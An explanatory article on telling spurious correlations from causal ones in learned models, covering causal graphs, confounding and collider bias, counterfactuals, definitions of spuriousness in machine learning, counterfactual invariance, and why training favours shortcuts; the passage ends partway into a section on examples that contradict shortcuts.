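# Spurious correlations and causal regularities in learned models: how to tell them apart, and what follows for interventions and fairness

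## Prediction, causation and causal graphs

A spurious correlation is an association between two variables that does not come from either one causing the other. For example, ice cream sales and violent crime rise and fall together because hot weather increases both. Spurious correlations matter in machine learning because a model trained to predict will pick up any regularity that lowers its error, whether or not it is causal. This often does no harm. A police force could forecast violent crime from ice cream sales for as long as the weather drives both. But a mayor could not use that forecast to decide whether closing the ice cream shops would reduce violent crime.

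Probability theory alone has no notation for the difference between the forecaster's question and the mayor's. Most research on causality in machine learning uses the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes. Pearl's notation consists of diagrams of what causes what, accompanying equations, and a symbol, *do*, for acting on the world.

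### What a trained predictor estimates

Suppose a hospital has records of past patients. Let X be some recorded fact about a patient, such as whether doctors gave a certain treatment, and let Y be whether the patient died. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model to minimise its average error on the records. If the error measure is log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, the best possible output on average is P(Y | X), the probability of death among patients with the same value of X. With squared error, the best possible output is the average of Y in that group. Both quantities describe groups of patients as the hospital found them. A real model only approximates these quantities, because its data and its choice of functions are limited.

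A question like the mayor's concerns a different quantity, P(Y | do(X = x)), which is the distribution Y would have if someone set X to x for the whole population. In *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) treat conditioning as filtering. The analyst keeps the cases where X happened to equal x and looks at Y among them. Filtering changes nothing in the world, whereas an intervention changes X and may change other variables as a result.

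A two-dice game in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows how observing a value differs from setting it. Players see only the sum of the dice and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) is 1. If someone instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is still 0 only one time in six, so P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) is 1/6.

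Collecting more observational records is not enough to show whether a correlation is causal. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) points out that we cannot tell from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing a symptom would cure the disease. He writes that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption", which observational data alone cannot test. Causal graphs are one way to make such assumptions explicit.

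### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, an equation for each one, and a probability distribution over background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Each equation gives a variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for the background factors that bear on it. For the hospital, with the severity of the illness included, there are three equations:

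severity = f₁(U₁)

treatment = f₂(severity, U₂)

death = f₃(treatment, severity, U₃)

The functions can take any form, and we do not need to know what they are. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, with causes on the right and the effect on the left. Ordinary algebra does not preserve this direction. If a symptom equals a multiple of a disease's severity plus noise, we can rearrange the equation to put severity alone on the left, even though symptoms do not cause diseases. The geneticist Sewall Wright addressed this in the 1920s by drawing arrows beside the equations.

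Those arrows make up the causal graph. An arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, here severity → treatment, severity → death and treatment → death, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Leaving arrows out is what makes the strong assumptions. As Pearl explains, drawing an arrow only allows for an influence, whose size (possibly zero) remains to be estimated, whereas omitting one assumes there is no direct influence. The simple versions of the theory also assume that the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes.

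The intervention do(treatment = 1) replaces the equation for treatment with "treatment = 1" and leaves the other equations unchanged. On the graph, this removes every arrow into treatment. The replacement assumes that the other mechanisms work as before, but they may not. *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of the textbook by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, gives the example of a drug forced on a patient despite religious objections, which might affect recovery differently from the same drug assigned in the usual way. A modeller who expects such side effects has to include them in the graph.

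### Chains, common causes and common effects

Any path through a causal graph is built from three patterns, each with three variables. The patterns differ in when they produce a correlation and in how conditioning affects it.

In a chain, A → B → C, the middle variable is a mediator, meaning that it lies on a causal path from A to C. For example, longer working hours leave runners less time to train, and less training makes them slower, so working hours correlate with race times. In this example, working hours affect race times only through training, so among runners who train for the same number of hours, knowing their working hours doesn't help predict their race times. Conditioning on the mediator removes the correlation, even though working hours do affect race times.

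In the ice cream example, temperature is a confounder, a common cause that makes ice cream sales and crime correlate. This structure is called a fork, A ← B → C. Among days with the same temperature, the correlation disappears. A mediator also correlates with both of the other variables, so correlating with both is not enough to make a variable a confounder. Chains and forks produce the same pattern of correlations, which is one reason we often can't tell from data alone which way the arrows run.

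A common effect, A → B ← C, behaves in the opposite way. A and C are independent, but conditioning on B, which is called a collider, makes them correlate. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell illustrate this with two fair coins and a bell that rings if at least one coin lands heads. Before anyone hears the bell, the result of one coin doesn't help predict the other. Once the bell has rung, the chance that the first coin shows heads is 2/3. Learning that the second coin shows heads lowers that chance to 1/2, and learning that it shows tails raises it to 1. The coins don't influence each other and share no cause, so the correlation comes entirely from looking only at the cases where the bell rang.

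Conditioning on an effect of a collider can also make the collider's causes dependent. Suppose we don't hear the bell ourselves but rely on a witness who always reports a ring correctly and, when the bell stays silent, claims half the time that it rang. Given a report of ringing, the first coin shows heads with probability 4/7, and learning that the second coin shows heads lowers this to 1/2. The coins are still dependent, though less strongly than when we hear the bell. The way people are selected for a dataset can also condition on a collider unintentionally. If a college awards scholarships for musical talent or for high grades, talent and grades will be negatively correlated among scholarship holders, even if they are unrelated among all students.

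Most pairs of variables have several paths between them. Conditioning on a set of variables blocks a path if the set includes the middle variable of a chain or fork on it, or if the path has a collider and the set includes neither that collider nor any of its effects. When every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given the set. If any path is open, they are correlated, except in rare cases where influences cancel exactly. This rule is called d-separation.

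### From a misleading comparison to a causal effect

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe patients, 30% of the treated and 40% of the untreated die. Among mild patients, 5% of the treated and 10% of the untreated die. These invented rates give the following counts.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
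|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| All treated | 500 | 125 | 25% |
| All untreated | 500 | 80 | 16% |

Treated patients die more often than untreated patients overall (25% against 16%), but less often within each severity group. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A model trained to predict death from treatment alone would learn that treated patients have a higher risk of death. That prediction is correct, because a treated patient is probably a severe case.

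To find what treatment does, write x for treatment, y for death and z for severity. The graph lets the joint distribution break up into one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

P(x, y, z) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z)

The factor P(x | z) describes how doctors choose whom to treat. The intervention replaces that choice, so this factor drops out. The other two stay. The mix of severe and mild patients is the same whatever doctors decide, and a patient of given severity responds to the treatment in the same way whether a doctor chose it or a rule imposed it. Summing what remains over z gives the adjustment formula:

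P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

With treatment for everyone, the death rate is 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 17.5%. With treatment for no one, it is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 25%. Treating everyone therefore lowers mortality by 7.5 percentage points. The ordinary conditional probability has almost the same form:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

The raw and adjusted figures differ only in their weights. In the raw figure for treated patients, severe cases have a weight of 0.8, which is their share among the treated. In the adjusted figure, they have a weight of 0.5, which is their share among all patients.

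Confounding can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. In a hypothetical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if no one did. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly for a symptom that appears only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease. Those patients do well on the drug, but it kills the others.

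The adjustment formula is valid when the chosen variables meet the back-door criterion. The treatment must not affect any of them, directly or indirectly, and together they must block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. These paths carry correlation that the treatment does not cause. Each group must also contain both treated and untreated patients so that they can be compared. The criterion can be met without measuring every confounder. For example, if income affects both a patient's weight and the choice to take a drug, and affects recovery only through weight, adjusting for weight is enough even without data on income.

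Adjusting for every variable in the database can bias the estimate. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect under study, and adjusting for a collider can open a path that was closed. Pearl therefore warns against trying to condition on as many pre-treatment measurements as possible. The formula also provides no way to detect that the graph is wrong. If doctors also held back treatment from frail patients, and frailty raised the risk of death but was not recorded, the calculation would still return 17.5% and 25%, and both numbers would be wrong.

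The same data can support treating everyone or treating no one, depending on the causal graph. Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but doctors assigned treatment by coin toss and "severe" records a complication that set in afterwards. Treatment then raises the rate of the complication from 20% to 80%. Severity is now a mediator and no arrow enters treatment, so the raw comparison of 25% with 16% gives the true effect, and the data support treating no one.

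Randomised trials need no adjustment for confounding because a coin toss alone decides who gets the treatment, so P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X). Without a trial, an analyst can sometimes use a mediator to estimate the effect even when a confounder can't be measured. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and a hidden gene affects both smoking and cancer but not tar directly, measurements of smoking, tar and cancer are enough to compute the effect of smoking on cancer.

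### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts questions about data into three kinds. Questions of association are about what one observation indicates about another, such as how likely a treated patient is to die. In the invented hospital, the answer is 25%. Questions of intervention are about what would follow from an action, such as what share of patients would die if the hospital treated everyone. Here the answer is 17.5%. Counterfactual questions are about how a past case would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether a patient who received the treatment and died would have lived without it.

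Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised learning, the training of models on labelled examples, at the level of association. They also prove that, for almost all structural causal models, data at one level leave questions at the next level open. Even a perfect experiment may therefore fail to settle a counterfactual. Suppose a trial among severe patients confirms death rates of 30% with treatment and 40% without. The treatment may save 10 in every 100 patients and harm no one, in which case the woman who died would also have died without it. Or it may save 40 in every 100 and kill 30 others, in which case she would have lived without it. The trial results would be the same in both cases, because no one can observe the same patient both with and without treatment.

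Counterfactuals have had critics for this reason. In 2000, the statistician Philip Dawid objected to treating outcomes under incompatible actions as if they had a joint probability distribution. Pearl replies that each outcome belongs to its own modified copy of the model, and that the copies share the same background factors. This gives the joint probability a clear meaning for anyone who accepts the model's equations, but the equations remain just as hard to test.

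Given a full structural causal model, the computation takes three steps:

1. Abduction: use what happened to work out the noise terms for this individual.
2. Action: replace the equation of the variable in question with the hypothetical value.
3. Prediction: solve the changed model with the individual's own noise terms.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the example of Joe, a student in an after-school programme. All quantities are in standard deviations from the average. Homework equals 0.5 × time in the programme plus noise, and the exam score equals 0.7 × time in the programme plus 0.4 × homework plus noise. Joe's values are 0.5 for programme time, 1 for homework and 1.5 for the exam. They ask what he would have scored if his homework had been 2.

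Abduction gives a noise term for the exam of 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75, which represents everything else about Joe that affects his score. Action replaces the equation for homework with the value 2, which leaves his time in the programme at 0.5. Prediction then gives a score of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.9. This result is specific to Joe, rather than an average over students, because the calculation uses his own noise term.

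When the evidence does not fully determine the noise terms, abduction yields a probability distribution over them, and the answer is also a probability. In the drug example of Bareinboim and colleagues, about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug.

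## What makes a correlation spurious

So far, "spurious" has had its statistical meaning, which is only about causation. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the tidal range and the brightness of the night. The two are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon, so lighting the beach with floodlights would not change the tide.

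A correlation can be partly causal and partly spurious. In the invented hospital, treatment lowers mortality by 7.5 percentage points, yet the death rate is 9 points higher among treated patients than among untreated ones. The spurious part is 16.5 points, which is the gap between the causal effect of −7.5 and the observed difference of +9.

Machine-learning researchers often use "spurious" in other senses, such as for a correlation that disappears in new data or one that a model ought to ignore. These senses overlap with the statistical one, but the same correlation can be spurious in one sense and not in another.

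### Where non-causal correlations come from

Some correlations are accidents. If a researcher tests 1,000 unrelated features against an outcome at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will appear to correlate with it. *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2017) proves that any large enough database must contain correlations that come only from its size, even if the data are random. The proof doesn't identify which correlations are accidental, but those usually disappear in a fresh sample.

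When two variables share a cause, the correlation between them persists in fresh samples. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of memory in language-model agents, describes an agent doing household tasks in a simulator. When the task is to heat something, the memory system retrieves records of past tasks that mention a microwave, and the right action is to go to the microwave. The type of task determines both the records and the right action, but the agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions one.

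The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that whenever two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), he also held that the events are independent given that cause. Elliott Sober raised a well-known objection, using an example that San Pedro discusses in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen steadily, so they correlate, but each rose for its own reasons. More data would not remove this correlation as long as both keep rising.

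The way people enter a dataset can also create a correlation. Britain had few COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) considers a simplified case in which only front-line health workers and people with severe symptoms could get tested. Among those tested, health workers would seem less ill than everyone else, even if exposure at work made them sicker than the general population. Being tested is a collider because both occupation and symptoms affect it.

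Griffith and colleagues also discuss a study of users of a symptom-tracking app. Users taking ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely as others to report COVID-19. Among users who had been tested, the drugs looked mildly protective, if anything. The app's researchers found that non-random sampling could explain the original association.

In reverse causation, the outcome causes the feature. Flu causes fever, so fever helps predict flu. This correlation isn't spurious in the statistical sense, because one variable causes the other. But like a spurious correlation, it would mislead someone who hoped to cure flu by lowering the fever.

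Data leakage is a relationship that comes from how the data were collected, sampled or processed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. One study in their survey had data from the same patients in both its training and test sets, so a model could score well by recognising patients from the training set. Another predicted hypertension from whether patients took blood-pressure drugs. Doctors prescribe these drugs for hypertension, so the correlation has a causal explanation, but it is little help in diagnosing a new patient.

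Griffith and colleagues point out that confounding and reverse causation can make predictions more accurate, as long as the same causal structure holds where people use the model. Selection may not harm prediction either. A model trained on people tested for infection in London should work for people tested in the North East of England if the same factors determine who gets a test, but it would be worse at predicting infection in the population as a whole.

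### Four other meanings in machine learning

To find out how machine-learning researchers use the term, Bell and Wang searched an academic database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and retrieved 713 papers. They drew up four categories after closely reading 65 relevant papers, 49 from a random sample of 200 search results and 16 from bibliographies. They then applied the categories to the relevant papers among the remaining 513 results, which brought the final sample to 287 papers.

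| Reason for calling a correlation spurious | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise to new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Using it is harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some papers give several reasons. They are also approximate, because many papers never define the term and Bell and Wang often had to infer its meaning from the authors' reasons for objecting to a correlation. The search would also miss work that discusses confounding without using any of the three search terms.

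Each of the four non-causal meanings depends on a choice that researchers often leave unstated. Relevance depends on the task. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) treats the background, texture and secondary objects in an image as non-essential. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, that shows an angler holding a fish called a tench. The photograph is labelled "tench". The 1,000 possible labels don't include "angler" or "person", so the person counts as irrelevant only because of the list of labels.

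Whether a correlation generalises depends on where people will use the model. A correlation might hold in photographs from another city but fail in photographs from another continent. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so a researcher has to say which datasets matter.

Human-likeness requires a standard of human judgement. Image classifiers often rely on texture, such as an animal's fur, while people rely more on shape. But Bell and Wang note that visual perception differs between societies, and that many developers want systems that outperform people. A medical model might outperform doctors by using signs they overlook.

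Whether people judge a correlation harmful depends on what effects they are willing to accept. Online, mentions of minority groups correlate with abuse because those groups are often its targets. A filter that used this correlation would flag harmless posts containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian". More data from the same websites would not solve the problem, because the correlation is real and stable.

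### Cases where the definitions disagree

Four examples show how the statistical definition can diverge from the tests of generalisation and harm.

| Feature and prediction | Spurious in the statistical sense? | Fails to generalise? | Harmful to use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the night, to predict the tide | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Fever, to predict flu | No | Sometimes | No |
| Rainfall, to predict crop yield | No | Often | No |
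| Pregnancy, to predict absence from work | No | Rarely | Yes |

The moon will continue to affect both the tide and the brightness of the night, so a forecaster has no reason to discard the correlation between them. The correlation would fail near a new street lamp, because the lamp brightens the night without affecting the tide.

Fever is an anti-causal feature, meaning an effect of the thing being predicted. It is relevant and doctors use it, but it would mislead a model trained on untreated patients if the patients at a new clinic had taken medicine to lower their temperature.

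Rain can raise yields on dry land and lower them on waterlogged land. A model trained only on dry farms would learn a causal relationship that is wrong for waterlogged ones. Soil drainage is an effect modifier, a variable that changes the size or direction of an effect. Griffith and colleagues point out that a causal estimate can be valid for a sample but wrong for the wider population when effect modifiers are distributed differently in the two.

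Pregnancy leads to absence from work. An employer who rejected pregnant applicants for that reason would be using a causal and fairly reliable prediction to discriminate against them.

The right definition therefore depends on the purpose. Someone choosing an action needs the statistical definition, because a spurious correlation gives no information about what would happen if they changed the feature. A forecaster can use any correlation that will hold in the places and times the forecast covers. Decisions about people need a separate check for harm, since a correlation can be causal and stable but still unjust to use. Relevance is useful for specifying a task, for example by requiring a bird classifier to work against any background. Human-likeness matters mainly when the aim is to reproduce human judgement.

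### Words that depend on their context

All of these definitions are hard to apply to language, because a word's effect depends on the words around it. In 2021, Matt Gardner and colleagues argued that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects, using the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive reviews. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism.

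A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. In a simplified version of Eisenstein's argument, suppose a dataset contains four sentences in equal numbers:

- The pizza was delicious. (positive)
- The pizza was disappointing. (negative)
- The pizza wasn't delicious. (negative)
- The pizza wasn't disappointing. (positive)

In Eisenstein's example, each word appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so no single word helps predict the label. Yet changing "was" to "wasn't", or "delicious" to "disappointing", reverses the label every time. Eisenstein concludes that a useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the subject matter.

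Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to distinguish kinds of spurious features. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in an example with neither, adding the feature would produce the label.

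A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. The word "not" can score high on necessity. For example, "the differential will not grow" contradicts an earlier sentence saying that the differential adds up to a hefty sum over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But "not" scores low on sufficiency, because adding it to a sentence often doesn't create a contradiction.

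Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They acknowledge that this arguably makes every feature in language spurious to some degree. Their distinction between necessary and unnecessary features is more useful for deciding how to correct a model. A model should ignore the director's name, but it can't do the task if it ignores "not". In their experiments, removing necessary features from a model's internal representation significantly reduced its performance.

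### What is in the data and what the model uses

A model does not necessarily rely on every correlation in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests for this reliance in natural language inference, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposed surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, and Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten that correlated with a label. They then used a language model to edit sentences to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and measured how the predictions changed.

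BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a later version with more extensive initial training, relied on six, although both models learned the task from the same data. Neither relied on a pattern with words like "always" in the first sentence and words like "never" in the second, even though the odds of its associated label were ten times as high when the pattern was present. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effects may overstate how much any one pattern mattered.

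On film reviews, the same method found no reliance on any of 13 word patterns, although the patterns correlated strongly with the labels. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that words of praise correlate with positive labels because they express what the labels measure. The model may still have used such words, since replacing one word of praise with another preserves the sentiment and should not change the answer of a model that recognises praise.

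Some researchers call a feature spurious only if the model uses it. *Spawrious* (2023), which presents a set of test images, calls a correlated non-causal feature spurious if the classifier treats it as a feature of the class. On this view, relying on a feature becomes harmful when the feature alone is enough to produce a prediction, as when a classifier labels an empty field "cow".

### Counterfactual invariance

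Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the idea that some attributes shouldn't matter into a precise condition. Let X be the input and Z an attribute that should not affect the prediction, such as the genre of a film. Write X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had been z, with everything else left alone. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for all values z and z′,

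f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

Replacing the comedy actor Adam Sandler with the romance actor Hugh Grant in a film review should not change the predicted star rating. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same condition to reward models, which score language models' answers, so that an answer's length alone does not affect its score. In each application, an analyst has to decide which attribute should not matter.

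*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant to the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change to the input that should flip the label. Both are necessary, because a model that gives the same answer to every input passes every invariance test.

Datasets rarely contain two versions of the same review, so Veitch and colleagues looked for signs of invariance in ordinary data. They found that these signs depend on whether the label causes the text or the reverse.

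Suppose first that the label causes the text. A reviewer's opinion of a film, recorded as a star rating, shapes what they write, and so does the film's genre. Fans of romantic comedies also tend to give higher ratings than fans of horror. An invariant predictor can use only parts of the text that genre doesn't affect, such as general praise. Praise still correlates with genre through this path:

praise ← rating ← type of fan → genre

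Conditioning on the rating blocks the path. An invariant predictor's output is therefore independent of genre among reviews with the same rating, but not among all reviews. If 80% of reviews of romantic comedies and 40% of reviews of horror films are positive, a perfect predictor will predict "positive" more often for romantic comedies, and forcing it to do so equally often for both genres would introduce errors.

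Now suppose that the text causes the label. Shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it is helpful, and the predictor should ignore whether the review is positive or negative. Books tend to get more positive reviews, and people who buy books are more likely to vote reviews helpful. An invariant predictor can use features that sentiment doesn't affect, such as how clear the writing is. The path is now different:

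clarity → helpfulness ← type of product → sentiment

Helpfulness is a collider, so it blocks the path unless we condition on it. An invariant predictor's output is therefore independent of sentiment across all reviews, though not necessarily among reviews with the same helpfulness rating. For example, an unclear review that shoppers found helpful is more likely to be about a book, and so more likely to be positive.

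The right comparison also depends on what creates the correlation. When the text causes the label but selection creates the correlation, the right comparison is again among examples with the same label. This holds only if, once Z and the part of the text that Z doesn't affect are known, the rest of the text adds no information about the label.

The causal direction between a text and its label isn't always obvious. As Eisenstein notes, a writer may have a label in mind before writing, or an annotator may choose one after reading. Veitch and colleagues treat a well-known language inference dataset as a case where the label causes the text, because its annotators wrote sentences to fit labels they were given.

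Assuming the wrong causal direction between text and label can make a model worse. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT to predict from Amazon reviews whether a product belonged to the clothing category, and tried to make it ignore sentiment. The product category affects the text, so the right approach was to penalise dependence on sentiment among reviews with the same label. With this penalty, predictions changed less when the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. Penalising the dependence across all reviews made predictions change more than they did with no penalty.

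Invariance can also discard useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which shoppers find more helpful. Detail then mediates the effect of sentiment on helpfulness. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment must leave out this effect, even if including it would improve predictions everywhere.

Passing the observable test does not prove that a predictor is invariant. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show this with a simple model in which Z is 0 or 1. The prediction equals Z for half the people and 1 − Z for the other half. Half the predictions are 1 whatever the value of Z, so predictions are independent of Z, but changing Z would reverse every person's prediction. Fawkes and Evans prove that for yes-or-no predictions, no set of independence tests limits how often changing Z would change the prediction. Veitch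 and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient for invariance, though enforcing the right one did reduce sensitivity in their experiments.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only inputs that Z does not affect, directly or indirectly. If Z affects every input, the predictor must give everyone the same output. This is a severe restriction when Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, which may affect almost everything in a person's records. For such attributes, counterfactual invariance is equivalent to a criterion called counterfactual fairness.

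## Why training favours shortcuts

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but not in the conditions the model's designers care about. Models learn shortcuts for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is statistical. If a non-causal feature adds information about the label, the most accurate predictor on the training distribution uses it, and more data of the same kind will not change that. The second is how neural networks learn. Gradient descent, which trains a network through many small adjustments to its weights, tends to make the network rely on features that are easy to learn, even when a harder one predicts the label perfectly.

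### When the shortcut lowers the error

Coloured MNIST, a test from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), illustrates the statistical explanation. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using greyscale images from the MNIST collection. The researchers flip a random 25% of the labels, so even a model that reads every digit correctly matches the label only 75% of the time. They then colour each image red or green, so that the colour matches the label in 90% of cases in one training set and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test set.

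| Predictor | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|
| Shape rule | 75% | 75% |
| Colour rule | 85% | 10% |
| Network with ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Same training, greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

A predictor given both shape and colour still does best in training by following the colour. Shape favours the correct label by odds of 3 to 1, and colour by odds of 17 to 3. Their errors are independent, so the odds multiply. When shape and colour agree, they are right 94% of the time (odds of 17 to 1). When they disagree, colour is right 65% of the time, so the best predictor always follows colour, and shape affects only its confidence. At test, when the two agree, this predictor is still 94% confident but is right only 25% of the time.

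No general rule can exceed 85% in training, so the network that scored 87.4% must also have memorised some individual images. A larger training set with the same proportions would make memorising harder, but the most accurate rule would still predict from colour. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, states the general point as a theorem about ERM on data from one environment, meaning one source or condition of data collection. Coloured MNIST, however, has two training sets, and colour is less reliable in one than in the other. Invariant risk minimisation, the method the 2019 paper proposes, uses this difference to discount colour.

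The paper calls the correlation between colour and label spurious because it reverses in the test data. The correlation is not spurious in the statistical sense, because the researchers choose the colour according to the label, which makes colour an anti-causal feature.

Without the flipped labels, shape would predict the label perfectly and colour would add nothing. Many real tasks are like this noiseless version, because people label a photograph by looking at what it shows. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise hair colour. The hair in the picture determines the label, so the most accurate predictor doesn't need the person's gender. Yet networks trained on CelebA rely on gender, which correlates with hair colour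 in the photographs, and the statistical explanation cannot account for this.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple functions. Researchers had often credited it with helping networks to generalise. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can also make a network ignore useful features altogether. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in a boundary between the classes. A feature is simple if one cut-off separates the classes, and complex if the classes alternate in bands, so that a classifier needs several cut-offs.

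Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on images that each stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph. Images in the first class paired a 0 with a car, and those in the second paired a 1 with a truck. The photographs alone were enough for a network to reach 95.4% accuracy, but all four networks relied entirely on the digit. Randomising the photographs had no effect on their predictions, while randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

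The same thing happened in artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature. They could learn the complex features too, since they reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple one was absent.

Simplicity bias can reduce accuracy on the training distribution. When Shah and colleagues made the simple feature only 95% accurate and left the complex ones at 100%, networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data from the same distribution. An extensive search over training settings did not raise their accuracy.

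In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a two-layer network whose inputs are lists of +1s and −1s. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are the same. The third entry is a shortcut that usually equals the label. Neither of the first two entries correlates with the label on its own, so the network has to learn to combine them, but it can use the third entry directly.

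LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. They also prove that if the share of examples that contradict the shortcut shrinks fast enough as the lists get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on those that contradict it. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that frequent, strong spurious features similarly get ahead early in training, in a simplified model of it.

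LaBonte and Muthukumar find preliminary evidence that a network that learns a shortcut first eventually learns the true rule as well, if the share of examples contradicting the shortcut stays fixed. The network keeps the shortcut, and separate groups of neurons represent the two. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports a similar order on a version of Coloured MNIST, where the network quickly learns colour and the digit becomes dominant only later, though noise in the data can keep colour dominant.

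### Gradient starvation

Once a network has learned one feature, there may be little gradient left for learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength.

The usual classification loss causes this. With two classes, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive when the network's answer is right and grows with its confidence in that answer. The example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.007 at a margin of 5. If colour alone brings the margin to 5, the example has about 1/75 of the influence it had at 0. The same factor multiplies the gradient for every feature, so the network also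 nearly stops learning about shape from that example.

Formally, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. *Gradient Starvation* proves that this happens with two linked features of unequal strength, assuming a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. It also gives an example with an ordinary two-layer network and points on a plane. At first, only a curved boundary could separate the two classes, and the network used both the horizontal and vertical positions. After the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical position. Longer training, a different architecture and several standard ways of preventing overfitting made no difference.

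Gradient starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature still works at test time, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker patterns that may be accidental.

### The few examples that contradict the shortcut

Examples that contradict the shortcut keep a large influence on training because the network gets them wrong. Even so, Puli and colleagues show that the network may memorise these examples instead of learning the better feature.

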